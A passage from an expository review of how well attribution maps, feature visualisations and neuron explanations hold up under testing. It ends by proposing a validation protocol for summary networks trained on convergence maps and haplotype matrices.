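As with activation maximisation, one can object that training doesn't choose models at random from everything the architecture can express. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result is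 discouraging for convergence maps, though the test covered only a sample of ten pixels at a time and a single pixel may have a tiny effect.

These failures concern particular questions, such as what a small change to the input would do. Even if GradientSHAP's attributions don't predict that, they still divide up the difference between an estimate and the prior mean when the baselines are simulations from the prior. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to haplotype matrices, because a binary entry has no interval around its value. If a model adds up the effects of separate entries, integrated gradients from a baseline with the opposite value gives the exact effect of flipping an entry, but not necessarily if entries interact.

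Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out what a change to the input would do by making the change and running the model. They calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output can change no faster than its input. By their formula, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when one feature changes by up to 5%. For ten features that may interact, it takes about 20,000 runs for the chance to exceed 90%.

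Correlated input features can change rank when a network is retrained, even if the attribution correctly describes each network. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to every model, stable under retraining and free of ties all at once. If two features carry much the same information, some good models rely more on one and some more on the other, so a ranking that is correct for each model must reverse their order between models. When the features are interchangeable, retraining reverses the order half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

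Neighbouring pixels and linked columns of a haplotype matrix are often nearly interchangeable. Averaging scores over retrained networks makes the ranking of features stable, but gives interchangeable features equal scores. Caraker and colleagues estimate the number of networks needed to rank two features as 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average difference between their scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across networks. If σ is three times Δ, 25 networks are needed. If the differences are roughly Gaussian, this number leaves about a 5% chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order.

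### Can people predict a unit's response?

An explanation should help someone predict how a unit will respond to new data. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly. They then saw two new photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range and chose which one activated it more.

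In the main experiment, ten participants were right 92 ± 2% of the time with real photographs as references and 82 ± 4% with synthesised images, where ± is two standard errors. With no references, their accuracy was close to chance (50%). Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with real photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was larger, 91% against 72%, and experts did no better than beginners. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% with a real photograph and 64% with a synthesised one.

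Real reference images had an advantage because the test images were also real. The team replies that the purpose is to understand how units respond to natural images. The test also used only extreme photographs, so it measures how much the references help in an easy case.

Supporters of synthesis argue that its main benefit is separating the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder test of this claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. There were five groups of 50 people, all recruited online.

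| References or strategy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | About 67% |
| Real photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of real and synthesised images | 66–67% |
| No references | 60% |
| Always choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Always choose the copy whose hidden area varies less | 63% |

Synthesised images gave no clear advantage over real ones, and were only about four percentage points better than simple rules that ignore the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants. The squares were large, so the test could have missed knowledge of fine detail. Performance varied widely between units.

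Saliency maps haven't been much better at helping people predict what a network will do. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which the maps didn't help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which the maps helped only slightly with new images.

The accuracies probably don't transfer to scientific data, since people recognise birds far more easily than patterns in a haplotype matrix. Zhu and Cangelosi argue for synthesis on the grounds that real examples cover only what is in the dataset, but this argument would be weaker when a simulator can produce more examples. The prediction task itself would still transfer well. A scientist could inspect high-scoring simulations, write down a formula for what they seem to have in common, and use it to predict which of two new simulations has the higher summary value. Both simulations should have the same parameter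 values, because otherwise any formula that tracks the parameters will appear to work.

### Why low-scoring examples matter

Checking an explanation against only the highest-scoring examples can't show that it is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds only to pets. Its top images all show animals, so the explanation "animal" fits them perfectly, even though the unit doesn't respond to bears or flamingos.

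Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring explanations by making a correct explanation too narrow or too broad and checking whether its score fell. Only five methods passed both tests, including the ordinary correlation between the unit's values and the presence of the proposed feature across all the data. For a summary network, if dense clusters appear in the top 50 maps, the researcher also needs to know how often they appear in the other maps. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise testing an explanation on data other than those that suggested it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the search for an explanation statistically, as a learning problem in reverse, and derives guarantees of faithfulness from this.

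*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) compared top examples with low-scoring ones and with interventions as evidence of what activates a feature. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each intervention raised or lowered one feature inside an image network, and a decoder turned the altered activity back into a picture. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can read images, then used the evidence to predict which of two similar images activated the feature more. The comparison covered 1,000 features for each of the eight combinations of four image collections and two image networks.

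| Evidence given to the language model | Average accuracy over the eight combinations |
|---|---|
| Written description of the feature | 63.6% |
| Top examples | 66.8% |
| Top examples and interventions | 67.5% |
| Top and low-scoring examples | 71.7% |
| Top examples, low-scoring examples and interventions | 72.7% |

Low-scoring examples helped more than interventions in all eight combinations. Adding interventions to both kinds of example improved accuracy in seven of them, usually by one or two points. For features of individual image patches, interventions produced a change in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so a better decoder might make interventions more useful. The results describe what helps a language model, which may differ from what helps a person.

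Low-scoring examples are easy to obtain for a summary network, because the simulations used to find the highest values also contain the lowest. Scientists can also often intervene without a decoder by changing one physical property in the simulator, keeping the other random draws fixed where the program allows it, and rerunning the simulation.

### A proposed protocol for a summary network

A researcher could combine three of these tests by randomising the network's weights, retraining copies of it and using a simulator with a known answer. None of these studies combined all three on a jointly trained summary network, so this is only a proposal.

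The simulator with a known answer should come first, and its data should have the same format as the real data. For convergence maps, Gaussian maps would do. For haplotype matrices, one could simulate 20 chromosomes with independent columns. Each column gets k ones with probability proportional to k^(−θ), for k from 1 to 19, and the program places them at random. The posterior then depends only on how many ones each column has. Changing a 0 to a 1 in a column with k ones changes the log ratio of the posterior densities at θ = 1 and θ = 2 by

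log((k + 1)/k)

This is 0.69 for a column with a single 1 and 0.10 for a column with ten, provided the change doesn't fill the column. Every 0 in the same column should therefore have the same score. Columns with the same number of ones should also have the same scores, so vertical bands like those in the Neanderthal maps would be easy to identify as errors.

The researcher would train the summary network and density estimator on these tables, then flip each entry and record how the network's log ratio changes. The researcher would compare those changes with the exact formula to check whether the network has learned the right answer, and with the saliency map to check whether the map is faithful to the network. These comparisons should be kept separate because a faithful map of a badly trained network will disagree with the formula.

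The researcher would next repeat the weight randomisation test with the real simulator, randomising the network layer by layer with several sets of weights and comparing both signed and unsigned maps. Any number intended for publication, such as the share of saliency in dense regions, needs the same comparison. For activation maximisation, the researcher would repeat the search on the random networks with identical settings. A pattern that also appears in these networks probably comes from the architecture or the penalties.

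The last step is to train perhaps ten copies of the network from different starting weights and compute maps for the same datasets with each. The output being explained should again have a fixed meaning, such as a posterior mean or a log ratio. If the copies give similar posteriors but different maps, a map from one copy may still describe that copy correctly, but it is poor evidence about which features of the data matter in general. The formula from Caraker and colleagues can then be used to check whether ten copies are enough to rank the features of interest.

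Ten training runs may take too much compute for large cosmological simulations, and Aymerich and colleagues had enough for only one per experiment. The known-answer test takes much less because it needs only small artificial datasets, and a method that fails it is not worth putting through the other two steps.
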